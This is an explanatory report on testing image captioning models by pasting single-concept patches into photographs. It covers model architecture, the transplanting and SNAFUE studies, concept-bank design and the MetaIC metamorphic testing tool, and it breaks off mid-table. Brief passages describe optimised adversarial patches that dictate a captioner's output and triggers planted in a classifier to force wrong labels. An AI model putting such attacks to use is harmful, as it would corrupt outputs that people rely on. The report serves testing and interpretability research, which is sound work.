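# Probing image captioning models by inserting patches that show a single concept

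## Background: captioning models and the patch insertion experiment

An image captioning model takes a picture and writes a sentence describing it. In a patch insertion experiment, the experimenter pastes a small picture of one recognisable thing into a photograph, has the model caption the photograph with and without this patch, and compares the two captions.

In one trial, a model might caption a photograph "a kitchen with a wooden table and four chairs" (the captions here are invented for illustration). The experimenter then pastes a small dog onto the floor beside the table, and the caption becomes "a dog standing in a kitchen next to a table". The new caption adds the dog, omits the chairs, and makes the kitchen the setting instead of the subject. This comparison shows only how adding this dog to this photograph changes the caption. Repeating the experiment with many photographs, many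 pictures of dogs, and pictures of other things starts to show which concepts change a model's captions most, and how.

In real trials, the caption can leave out the inserted object. In *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2022) pasted a dog next to two horses, and the caption was "a group of horses stand in a grassy field", which doesn't mention the dog.

No published study seems to run the full experiment on a current captioning model. Some studies insert objects and collect free captions from older models, others ask newer models questions, and others test systems that only choose a class or draw boxes around objects. The model's task and age therefore matter when interpreting each result.

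### From squares to sentences

According to *LRCP* (2026), most current vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, have the same three parts: a vision encoder that turns pixels into vectors, a projector that converts those vectors into the format a language model uses, and the language model itself.

The encoder usually follows a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares P pixels on a side, which gives N = HW/P² squares. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. A stack of self-attention layers follows. In each layer every square's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one square's query with the keys of all the squares, turns the scores into weights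 that sum to one, and hands the square a weighted sum of all the values:

output = softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. What comes out at the end is still one vector per square, but each vector now contains something from the rest of the image.

Most models then reduce the number of vectors before the language model receives them. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 56 × 56 = 3,136 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a vector for each. A small network then compresses each block of 2 × 2 vectors into one, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). This leaves 784 vectors, called image tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) lists the same number for this image size. Google's Gemma 3 divides the same image into 4,096 squares and averages their vectors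 down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so each token covers 56 by 56 pixels.

Token counts matter when choosing a patch, because the same patch can give one language model far fewer vectors than another. A pasted dog 160 pixels wide and high covers about 3 percent of the picture for both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, but it touches 25 to 36 of Qwen3-VL's 784 tokens and 9 to 16 of Gemma 3's 256, depending on how it lines up with the grid.

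The language model acts as the decoder. It receives the image tokens V along with an instruction T such as "describe this image", and produces the caption one word (or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole caption Y is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the image, the instruction and the words so far:

p(Y | V, T) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | V, T, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

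If the model samples from these probabilities, the same photograph can get different captions on different runs. Models also differ in how the image reaches the decoder. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL places image tokens in the same sequence as the text, while Llama-3.2-Vision reads them through separate attention layers. Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so information about a pasted object can reach the language model by more than one route.

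Much of the published evidence on inserted objects comes from older captioners, which worked differently. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) describes one such system. An object detector, Faster R-CNN, first proposes rectangular regions and keeps those it can assign to some class with enough confidence. It averages the features inside each region into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A recurrent network then writes the caption word by word, computing new weights over the regions before each word, so a region can count heavily for "horse" and hardly at all for "grass". According to the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021), region features were the de facto standard in captioning for years.

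Whether a model works on detected regions or on a grid of squares matters a lot in an insertion experiment. If the detector draws no box around a pasted dog, the decoder gets no vector for the dog, only information from any dog pixels that fall inside other boxes. A model that works on squares passes along every part of the image, so a missing dog must have been lost later, when the encoder mixed information across squares or when the decoder chose words. More generally, Vo (2026) writes in *From Pixels to Prompts* that regions suit tasks about separate objects but may lose the global context that a grid of squares keeps.

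Yu and colleagues give an example of the older design failing. The captioner Oscar described their background image as "a couple of horses standing in the grass in a field". With a single giraffe pasted in, it wrote "a couple of giraffes and a horse walking in a field". The detector's box for the giraffe overlapped the horses a good deal, and Yu and colleagues think the resulting mixed region vector made the decoder count one horse as a giraffe.

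### Why a small insertion can rewrite the sentence

In that example, pasting in one animal changed the number of horses in the caption, turned "standing" into "walking" and removed the mention of grass. Box overlap might explain the change in count, but it doesn't obviously explain the change in verb. Models without boxes have other ways to spread a local change.

Self-attention in the encoder connects every square of the image with every other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far these connections reach in their image classifiers and found that some spanned most of the image even in the lowest layers. *ConvCue* (2026) points out that an image token, although it has a location, may also carry context from elsewhere in the picture. The tokens for a kitchen table can therefore change when a dog appears on the floor, even though the table's pixels stay the same.

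The decoder writes a caption one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it, so an early change alters everything after it. Once a caption has begun "a dog", a verb is a likely next word, and a kitchen can only come in later as the setting. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traced something like this dependence in Qwen3-VL. The model saw a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and was asked for the letters inside, say, every heart. At every step it works out its place in the list from the answers already written, then goes to the nearest panel it hasn't yet covered. The study used question answering on synthetic images, with a further check on list questions about photographs, because it is hard to control which objects a model names in an open description, or in what order. If free captions work in a similar way, an extra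 object adds a word and also changes what the model writes about next.

Captions are also short and leave things out. *PatchGate* (2026) reports that a vision-language model's captions covered 49.4 percent of the visible objects on AMBER, a benchmark that checks which objects a description names. The paper's method raised this to 56.0 percent. Because space is limited, a new object may replace an old one in the caption. An unchanged caption is also weak evidence that the model failed to register the patch, since models routinely leave out objects they have evidence for.

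There is direct evidence that local edits to an image can change the wording of free captions. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a diffusion model refilled damaged regions of photographs and a fixed captioning model described the originals and the repaired versions. Small flaws in the repairs were associated with swapped objects and changed attributes in the captions, even where the repaired image looked coherent. The experiment did not insert a concept, so a caption change after patch insertion may come from the pasting rather than from the concept the patch shows.

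### What insertion adds to observation

Suppose a model's captions for photographs of dogs often include the word "park". The model might be responding to the dog, or to the grass, since people photograph dogs in parks. Captions of ordinary photographs can't settle this, because dogs and grass appear together in them. Pasting a dog into a photograph of a kitchen separates the two. The experimenter chooses where the dog goes, and every pixel outside the patch stays the same.

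The notation is simple. Write x for the background image, the photograph that receives the patch; a for the inserted patch; and x ⊕ a for the combined image. If m is a mask equal to 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, then

x ⊕ a = m · a + (1 − m) · x

The notation x ⊕ a omits the patch's size and position, which the experimenter has to fix or vary deliberately. The experiment compares p(Y | x) with p(Y | x ⊕ a), the distributions of captions the model gives for the photograph without and with the patch. Any difference beyond sampling variation is an effect of the insertion.

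That is a causal claim about the whole insertion. Besides adding a dog, the patch creates a hard edge, changes the lighting, makes the scene unlikely and hides whatever was behind it. To attribute the effect to the concept, the experimenter also has to insert a patch that does all of this but doesn't show a dog.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows how much such a comparison can matter, though it changes the model's internal state rather than the picture. For each of 108 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, the experiment picked a concept that was absent according to the labels and pushed the model's internal state in the direction associated with it. When asked whether the object was in the image, the model said yes 7 percent of the time without the push and 12 to 19 percent with it, but an unrelated concept or a random direction raised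 the rate about as much. Without these comparisons, the increase would have looked like a small effect of the chosen concept. In one-sentence captions, the model never named the absent concept without the push, or with the unrelated or random one. It named the concept in 42 percent of captions at the stronger of two settings, and in 87 percent when the push was applied to the image tokens.

The literature uses "patch" in three senses. An *inserted patch* is a small picture pasted into a photograph, and in this report "patch" alone means only this. Papers on vision encoders also use the word for the squares into which a model divides an image. *Activation patching* is a technique for studying how a network works, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes.

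### Object transplanting in 2018

The experiment's design goes back to work on object detectors. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, moved it around a photograph of a living room, and ran a detector at each position. In many places the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Its output also changed for objects the elephant didn't touch. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

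They then repeated this with random pairs of COCO images. Using the outlines that come with the dataset, they copied only the object's pixels from one image and slid the object across the otherwise unchanged second image in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand test images for a typical pair. They tested five detectors. In one example, where a keyboard was placed among hot dogs, the strongest detector relabelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. Unfamiliar combinations can't explain all the errors, since errors also appeared when they copied an object to another spot in its own photograph.

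To measure the disturbance, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 29 images and moved the transplanted object in finer steps of 5 pixels. They matched the boxes detected before and after insertion, excluding the transplanted object's own box, and scored the agreement from 0 to 1. They counted a location as affected if its score fell below a threshold. The table gives the percentage of affected locations.

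| Locations counted | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| Object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Object covers no original object | 4.5 | 9 | 22.4 |

At 0.99, even a slight shift in a box's outline counts as a change, so the 0.5 column better measures real changes of interpretation. In that column, the figure drops from 20.6 to 4.5 percent when the object covers nothing. Much of the disturbance therefore comes from hiding things, and the effect at a distance, though real, is much smaller than the living-room pictures suggest.

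Rosenfeld and colleagues offer several explanations but don't claim to have separated their effects. Pasting leaves abrupt edges unlike those in the training photographs. Pooling layers make a network's output sensitive to small shifts in position. A detector may have learned which objects go together and misread a scene that breaks the pattern. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap a stronger box, so hiding one object can restore a discarded box, which can in turn change detections elsewhere in the image.

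They favour an explanation they call feature interference, in which the features a detector uses to classify an object include signal from pixels that don't belong to it. They tested this on a partly visible cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. Also blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box changed it to "cat", and then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog".

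The study tested detectors, not captioners, so how much of this carries over to captioning is a matter of inference. Captioners that work on image tokens have no counterpart to the suppression of overlapping boxes, although older, region-based captioners inherited it. Interference looks more likely to carry over, because self-attention mixes information across the whole image. The study came closest to language in a side test of Google's text-reading service on only a couple of images, where the service read the same sign as "dog bi" or "La Cop" depending on the position of a distant keyboard. Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared each altered image only with the untouched photograph, never with one that carried a blank shape of the same outline, so their figures can't separate the effect of pasting in an elephant from the effect of pasting in any object of that size.

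## Choosing patches that show one concept

No picture shows a concept and nothing else. The elephant that Rosenfeld and colleagues moved around an image of a living room was also a large grey shape with a particular texture, pose and lighting, any of which could have changed the detector's output. An experimenter therefore needs several pictures of each concept, as different from one another as possible, so that the concept is the main thing they share. Each of these pictures is an *exemplar*. A *concept bank* is the list of concepts an experiment uses, with the exemplars for each.

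Researchers already define concepts this way for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept matters to a classifier's decision. To define "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets. The TCAV score is the share of pictures of a class, such as zebra, for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for the class.

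The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search to show that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This is presumably because people photograph dumbbells in someone's hand. A dumbbell patch cropped from such a photograph would also show an arm.

A patch can also bring to mind a concept it doesn't show. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, built a bank of objects to add to photographs. They asked GPT-5 which objects often appear in pictures with each of nine classes, and people narrowed the answers to four per class, such as a birdcage, a nest, a feather and a feeder for "bird". Four more objects (an umbrella, a clock, a TV and a suitcase) had no strong link to any class. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a recent vision-language model, then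 had to classify the main object in pictures with four added objects. Objects linked to a different class lowered its accuracy most, while objects linked to the right class did little or no harm. The model chose from a fixed set of answers, but a captioner might make the same association and mention a bird when the patch shows only an empty cage. It therefore makes sense to note such associations when building the bank, since they could explain a stray "bird" in the captions.

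### Where patches come from

A segmented cut-out contains only the object's own pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues used such cut-outs, as did Yu and colleagues. The difficulty is getting the outline. Hand-drawn outlines exist only for the categories a dataset covers. Tools such as LangSAM, which Bae and colleagues used to measure the area of objects, can cover more concepts because they find an object from a written description. But if the outline is slightly too wide, the cut-out includes a rim of the old background. And if a table hid half of the object in the original image, the cut-out shows only the other half.

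A rectangular crop can come from any photograph and doesn't require tracing the object's outline, but it also includes some of the background. A crop of a dog often includes grass, which brings back the confusion between dog and grass that inserting a patch was supposed to remove.

Patches can be made by shrinking whole photographs from a labelled dataset. Each label usually names only one of the things in the picture, though, and the bank can't contain a concept that nobody labelled. Image searches don't depend on these labels, and the web is also a source of logos and graphics, but someone has to sort the results. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists this preparation as a drawback of TCAV and describes a way to reduce it by cutting many pictures of one class into segments at several scales, grouping similar segments, and treating each group as a concept. People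 may not be able to name every group.

Image generators can produce almost any concept and draw it directly into the scene. Bae and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's image editing model, to add objects while preserving the main one. They chose this method because simple overlays can cause a model to output comments that the image might be a composite or an edited photo. In a captioning experiment, such a comment would count as a caption change, although it has nothing to do with the concept.

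However, a generator may redraw the whole picture, so pixels outside the new object may also change. The edited images in this dataset also had a different resolution from the originals, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224. People inspected the results and rejected images in which the main object had vanished, the added object was the wrong thing or covered the main one, an object from another class had appeared, or text gave away the answer. They had to regenerate only 367 of 48,600 images (0.76 percent), but the criteria don't cover subtler background changes, which could also alter a caption.

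For a captioning study, a sensible compromise may be to generate the object alone on a plain background, cut it out, and paste it into the photograph as usual. This keeps the rest of the photograph identical, but the pasted object's hard edge remains a known problem to control for.

### Checking a patch before using it

The easiest check is to caption the patch by itself. If another model or a person names the intended concept, the picture shows it. If the captioner under test also names it, the captioner can recognise the picture when it appears alone. A caption that leaves the concept out after insertion must then have some other cause.

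Captions tend to name the object and omit its properties. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) took five sets of ten patches that had caused a classifier to mislabel photographs. They used BLIP, a captioner released in 2022, to describe each patch, and ChatGPT to summarise what the ten descriptions in each set had in common. The summaries were right for a set of cats and a set of children. But ChatGPT summarised a set of black-and-white things as "birds" and a set of red and orange cars as vehicles, mainly cars, and it found no common theme for a set of objects with parallel bars. Colour was probably the important property of the cars, since they had made the classifier answer "fiddler crab". Newer captioners write longer descriptions, but it is safer to ask directly about colour, texture, material and setting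 than to hope that the caption mentions them.

The check should also show the patch at the size it will have in the photographs. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) describe a synthetic patch that clearly showed a crane when viewed as a full image, and the classifier also labelled it a crane. When they pasted the patch into photographs, it pushed the classifier towards "pufferfish". They suspect that shrinking the patch weakened the fine, crane-like details and left the colours and patterning of a pufferfish more prominent. A vision-language model with large image tokens could lose detail in the same way, so the patch should go on a plain canvas at its final size before anyone captions it. Casper and colleagues also point out that spotting the features of a class is a different task for someone who already knows the class.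 People who check patches should therefore name them without knowing the intended concept.

Patches that contain writing need a separate check, because the lettering on a taxi or a cereal box can give a model the name of the concept without the model recognising the object. Kim and colleagues studied this with classifiers they trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed on it. In one version of the training set the word always matched the picture, and in the others a random word replaced it with some probability. They then tested the networks on pictures without words, where a network that had relied on the word should do badly. All the networks relied more on the picture than on the word for cabs, but some relied on the word for cucumbers. So an experimenter can't assume that writing has the same influence on every concept in the bank after testing only one.

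The simplest remedy is to cover the writing and run the trial again. If the mention rate (the share of captions that name the concept) falls sharply, the original result depended partly on the writing.

Exemplars that each pass these checks can still share an unintended feature. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" concept from a set of photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the concept had picked up suits and ties. Sorting unrelated pictures by their similarity to a concept's exemplars and inspecting the highest-ranked ones can reveal similar problems in a concept bank.

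In TCAV, even a random set of pictures yields a direction, which can look meaningful by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5, the score they expected of a meaningless direction. The test removed a spurious result that "dotted" mattered for zebras. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that trains directions on pairs of random sets and accepts a concept if its mean score differs from that of the random directions at p < 0.01.

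Pasting in sets of random pictures provides a comparison, showing whether ten pictures of dogs change the captions in ways that ten random pictures don't. Random pictures will rarely produce the word "dog", so the comparison is most useful for broader changes that almost any pasted picture could cause, such as losing part of the original description. The number of exemplars also limits what can be concluded. Pasting ten dogs into a hundred photographs gives a thousand captions, but these still come from only ten dogs, and one very striking dog can account for much of the average.

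### Separating the fire engine from the red and the writing

Suppose the bank contains a photograph of a red fire engine with "FIRE" painted on its side, and pasting it into a photograph of a car park produces the caption "a red fire truck in a car park". The patch shows at least three concepts: fire engine, red and writing. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "red" was important for the class "fire engine" in a widely used classifier, so the worry that a model may be responding to the colour is justified, at least for classifiers.

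More photographs of red fire engines won't help, since they all share the same three concepts. The experimenter needs exemplars in which colour, lettering and type of vehicle vary independently. Some fire engines are yellow, and image editing can recolour a vehicle or remove its lettering. A delivery van is a good substitute for the engine because it is also a large road vehicle. Two options for each of three properties give eight exemplars. The last column of the table shows the percentage of captions that mention a fire engine. The numbers are invented. The background photographs contain no fire engines, so the mention rate without a patch is zero.

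| Vehicle | Colour | Lettering | Captions naming a fire engine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | Red | "FIRE" | 90 |
| Fire engine | Red | None | 80 |
| Fire engine | Yellow | "FIRE" | 70 |
| Fire engine | Yellow | None | 40 |
| Van | Red | "FIRE" | 50 |
| Van | Red | None | 0 |
| Van | Yellow | "FIRE" | 30 |
| Van | Yellow | None | 0 |

Testing only the original patch would give an effect of 90 points, but the concept "fire engine" accounts for only part of it. The four engines average 70 percent and the four vans 20 percent, so the vehicle itself accounts for 50 points. Red vehicles average 55 percent and yellow ones 35, a difference of 20 points. Vehicles with lettering average 60 percent and those without it 30, a difference of 30 points.

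The individual rows are more informative than the averages. Red has no effect on its own, since the model never calls the plain red van a fire engine, but it doubles the rate for an engine without lettering. The word can make the model call even a yellow van a fire engine. A reasonable conclusion is that the model recognises a fire engine from its shape less than half of the time, and that colour and text account for much of the rest.

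The experimenter should also search the captions for the other two concepts. A caption that gains "a red truck" mentions the colour and the vehicle but not the fire engine, and one that gains "a truck with the word fire on it" mentions the text. An experimenter who counts only "fire engine" would score both as failures.

Each row needs several different engines or vans, for the reason given above. Texture can vary in the same way as colour, by adding a line drawing or a toy engine, which keep the general shape but lose the look of painted metal. Some properties can't be separated, though, so "fire engine" in this design means everything that distinguishes the engines from the vans, including ladders, hoses and blue lights. Each further property with two options also doubles the number of exemplars in a full design, so it is probably best to run full designs only for concepts that have already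 shown a large effect.

### From synthetic patches to natural ones

In the fire engine example, someone chooses the concept first. Another approach is to start with the model and search for the pictures that change its output most. Casper and co-authors developed it in three studies of ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

Casper and colleagues' 2021 study first used an image generator to make synthetic patches that pushed a ResNet-50 classifier towards a chosen class wherever they were placed in the photograph. Earlier methods adjusted pixels directly and tended to produce noisy patterns. The generator's patches contained shapes that people could describe, so the researchers called them *feature-level adversaries*. For example, patches for changing "bee" into "fly" contained coloured circles.

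A person then looked for a motif in the patches and guessed a rule, in this case that adding colourful balls to a picture of a bee makes the classifier label it a fly. The guess could be wrong, because a synthetic patch can contain details that affect the network's output but that people don't notice. The researchers therefore ran a copy/paste test, which inserts one natural picture into another to see whether the output changes as predicted. They pasted a traffic light, which has the same motif, into a photograph of a bee that the classifier had labelled a bee with 55 percent confidence. The classifier then labelled the photograph a fly with 97 percent confidence. A similar test suggested that adding blue objects could change the label from Indian elephant to African elephant.

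The examples show that such rules can be right, but not how often. For most pairs of classes, the researchers tried ten natural patches. Their figures show only the six photographs, out of 50, in which the patch most increased confidence in the new class. The researchers describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

Casper and colleagues automated the guessing in 2022 with SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a network computes for a picture, here taken from the layer just before the output of a ResNet-18 classifier. For a pair of classes, such as envelopes that the classifier should mistake for cartons, the search runs as follows:

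1. Make 30 synthetic patches that push the classifier from the original class to the new one, and keep the ten that do so best.
2. Compute embeddings of these ten and of 265,457 natural pictures.
3. Compare every natural picture with every synthetic patch by cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|), which is high when two embeddings point the same way. Features that vary a lot between the synthetic patches count for less, and the more successful patches count for more.
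4. Keep the 300 natural pictures closest to any synthetic patch. Leave out pictures for which the classifier already ranks the new class among its top ten answers, because those may simply show it.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the original class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the new class most.

The embeddings let the search paste only 300 pictures per pair, where a brute-force search would have to paste every natural picture. The search computes the embeddings for all the natural pictures only once.

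Each patch was 100 pixels square and covered about 15 percent of a photograph 256 pixels square. A patch's score is the share of photographs that the classifier assigns to the new class with the patch, minus the share without it. This is the same calculation as the mention effect in a captioning experiment, but with a class instead of a word.

SNAFUE first found working patches for all nine copy/paste results on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and colleagues knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, pairing each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the classifier most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural pictures it selected, 3,451 (6.9 percent) succeeded at least half the time under random placement. The best picture met this mark for 963 of the 5,000 pairs. The researchers also cut patches from the centre of photographs of the new class itself and screened them at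 the same ratio, and 10.4 percent of those met the mark. So pictures that were supposed to show something else worked about two-thirds as often as pictures of the class itself.

The pairs in that test were easy. When the researchers instead tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related classes, such as a fire engine or a street sign, only one of 1,000 natural pictures succeeded at least half the time, though about 54 percent worked on at least one photograph.

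There are two reasons to read the figures with caution. SNAFUE seems to have chosen its patches on the same photographs it later scored them on, since ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class and both the screening and the reported scores use 50. This would inflate its scores and those of the comparison patches. A captioning study can avoid this by choosing exemplars on one set of background images and measuring their effect on another. The filter also let through some pictures that nearly matched the target class. In a search for patches that make a classifier label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, several of the selected pictures showed African elephants.

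### How well people can name what SNAFUE finds

Patches showing cats made the classifier label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it label bicycles built for two as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training data, and a captioner that has learned similar associations might well show similar effects. In other cases, black-and-white birds led to the label "killer whale" and parallel lines to "spatula", which they attribute to how the network represents pictures.

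Other sets were coherent but ambiguous. The pictures that changed the model's output from redbone to vizsla, both brown dog breeds, repeatedly showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was impossible to tell from inspection alone which of these mattered. The fire engine design would help here because it varies the shared features one at a time.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well people could use pictures to identify triggers that the researchers had planted in a model. They trained a ResNet-50 to give a wrong label whenever a particular trigger appeared, using 12 triggers that included a smiley face, a clownfish and a fork. Each of 1,000 participants saw pictures produced by one search method, or by all of them together, and picked the trigger from eight options. Feature-level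 adversaries and SNAFUE were among the best methods, but with any single method people picked the right trigger no more than half of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Natural pictures make a concept easier to name, but a person's reading of a set of patches remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by inserting another patch.

### What carries over to captioners

All three studies tested older convolutional classifiers. A classifier picks one answer, so a patch has to outweigh the main object to affect that answer. In the 2021 study, pasting shrunken photographs of a class into random photographs gave an average confidence in that class of only 0.0024. A captioner can mention both the main object and the patch, so it should be far more likely to mention a dog when the patch is an ordinary picture of one.

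No published work seems to have extended the SNAFUE search to a captioner. The 2022 study used BLIP to describe the patches, not to caption photographs containing them. An extension looks feasible. The captioner's vision encoder could supply the embeddings, and the probability of a word in the caption could replace confidence in a class. An experimenter could also skip the synthetic starting patches and screen a concept bank by pasting its images into photographs.

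The closest result on free captions is still from *Did I See It or Think It?*, which changed a model's internal state instead of its input image. When the experiment added an unrelated concept for comparison, that concept appeared in 4 percent of captions, close to the 5 percent for the chosen concept at the weaker of the two strengths. This supports the idea that a concept can change a caption in its own specific way, but the experiment did not test whether the encoder can recognise a small picture in an unusual place, which a patch depends on.

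### Why optimised patches answer a different question

Existing work has changed captions by altering a small part of an image, but with patterns optimised numerically against a particular captioner. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *CAPatch*, showed that a printed pattern covering 5 percent of the image could corrupt the captions of three older captioners, with a success rate above 73.1 percent on video recordings. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, altered 7 of the 577 squares into which BLIP divides an image and produced the chosen captions in 94 to 96 percent of cases.

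These results are about security. If an optimised pattern makes BLIP write "balloon", the picture contains no balloon, so the caption is not evidence of how BLIP responds to balloons. An experimenter also cannot collect ten examples of the pattern or vary its colour while keeping the concept fixed, because the pattern shows no concept that a person could name and look for elsewhere. Casper and colleagues note that even a synthetic patch that resembles an object has this weakness, since its effect may come from a hidden motif and not from the resemblance, so they moved on to natural pictures.

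Seven squares of optimised pattern, about 1.2 percent of the image, were enough to determine BLIP's whole caption. So if a natural patch of that size or larger leaves a caption unchanged, the reason can't simply be that an area that small can't affect the output.

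## Testing captions by adding or removing an object

To find bugs in captioning models, software testers have already pasted natural objects into many photographs and compared the captions before and after. Testers usually find bugs by comparing a program's output with the right answer, but a photograph has no single right caption. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing the input in a known way and checking that the output changes as it should. If a tester adds a cow to a photograph of a beach, the caption should mention the cow and otherwise stay the same.

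Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a tool called MetaIC. It cuts an object out of one photograph, pastes it into another, collects captions for the second photograph with and without the object, and reports the pair if the captions break either of two rules. They tested Microsoft's Azure captioning service and five models from 2015 to 2021: two sizes each of Oscar and VinVL, and "Show, Attend and Tell". All six systems wrote free-form captions and predate the vision-language models in use today.

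### How MetaIC sizes and places the object

MetaIC uses Yolact++, a network that outlines and labels the objects in a picture, to take objects from Flickr photographs. The background images come from COCO. Yu and colleagues used only the 60 of COCO's 80 object classes that have one-word names, because their caption-processing software labels words one at a time. MetaIC pairs objects with backgrounds at random.

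The inserted object should be big enough to deserve a mention without overshadowing what is already there, so MetaIC bases its size on the objects in the background. For a background image b of area s_b containing N objects with areas a₁ to a_N, it computes a weighted average

S(b) = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(aᵢ / s_b) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / s_b)

Larger objects get only slightly more weight, because aᵢ / s_b always lies between 0 and 1. MetaIC then picks an area s for the new object at random between αS(b) and βS(b), and multiplies the object's height h and width w by √(s / hw), which preserves its proportions. If the largest background object covers less than 40 percent of the image, α = 0.8 and β = 1.3. Otherwise, α = 0.1 and β = 0.37.

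Suppose a horse covers 20 percent of a photograph and a dog covers 10 percent. The weights are 0.525 and 0.475, so S(b) is 0.525 × 20 + 0.475 × 10 = 15.25 percent of the image. The inserted object then covers between 12.2 and 19.8 percent. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a cow cut-out 300 pixels wide and 200 high would be resized to about 263 by 175 pixels to cover 15 percent. This area is the cut-out's width times its height, so the cow itself covers somewhat less.

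An object that covers 15 percent of an image has the area of about 118 of the 784 image tokens that Qwen3-VL computes for a picture 896 pixels square. If a captioner leaves out an object that large, it is unlikely to be because the object was too small. Some inserted objects are much smaller because S(b) is an average, not a total. For example, a photograph of ten people who each cover 2 percent of the image gets an object covering 1.6 to 2.6 percent. Object size therefore depends on the background, so the results can't show the effect of size alone.

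MetaIC measures overlap as the share of a background object's bounding box that the inserted object's box covers. It makes four versions of each composite, with overlaps of 0, up to 15, 15 to 30, and 30 to 45 percent. In each version, the overlap with the largest background object has to fall in that version's range, and the overlap with any other object can't exceed the top of the range.

MetaIC starts with the highest range and tries random sizes and positions until one satisfies both conditions. It then draws a line from the centre of the largest background object through this position to the edge of the image, and slides the object along the line, using binary search to find the other three positions. In one example with a target overlap of up to 15 percent, the first jump gave 0 percent, the second gave 17, and the third fell within the range. If the search runs out of attempts, MetaIC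 starts again with another image.

The four pictures have the same background, object and object size, which is a useful design to copy. However, the object is also farther from the main subject in the versions with less overlap, so position and overlap change together.

### The two rules

The first rule says that the new caption must name exactly the old objects plus the inserted one:

Objects(new caption) = Objects(old caption) ∪ {inserted object}

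The second rule covers whether each class is singular or plural in the captions. The inserted object's class must be singular if the old caption didn't name it and plural if it did. Any other class named in both captions must keep the same form.

After MetaIC inserted a bird into one image, the caption changed from "a group of elephants walking in a field" to "a group of elephants with a person in a garment", which breaks the first rule. In another pair, a single inserted cow appeared in the caption as "two cows", which breaks the second.

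Under the first rule, a caption fails if it mentions the cow but no longer mentions the dogs, or if it ignores the cow. An insertion experiment needs to distinguish these failures, since the first is displacement (the loss of mentions of things that were in the background image) and the second is a missing mention of the patch's concept. Neither rule covers verbs, colours or settings, so a caption can change "standing" to "walking" and still pass. Yu and colleagues plan to extend the test to verbs.

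### What MetaIC found

Yu and colleagues used 1,000 combinations of background and object at four overlap levels, so each system captioned 4,000 image pairs. Two of them separately checked every reported pair against the instructions given to COCO's human captioners, which include describing all the important parts of the scene, so leaving out an important object counted as an error. They confirmed a captioning error in 16,825 of the 18,161 pairs that MetaIC reported across the six systems. The tool's precision, the share of reported pairs that contain a real error, ranged from 84.9 to 98.4 percent depending on the system and the overlap.

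Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, so it doesn't measure how often captions fail. If a captioner failed on ten pairs out of 4,000 and MetaIC reported exactly those ten, MetaIC's precision would be 100 percent, but the captioner's failure rate would be 0.25 percent. The first two columns of this table give failure rates, found by dividing by all 4,000 pairs. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

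| System | Pairs reported (%) | Pairs with a confirmed error (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 96.4 | 94.5 | 98.1 |
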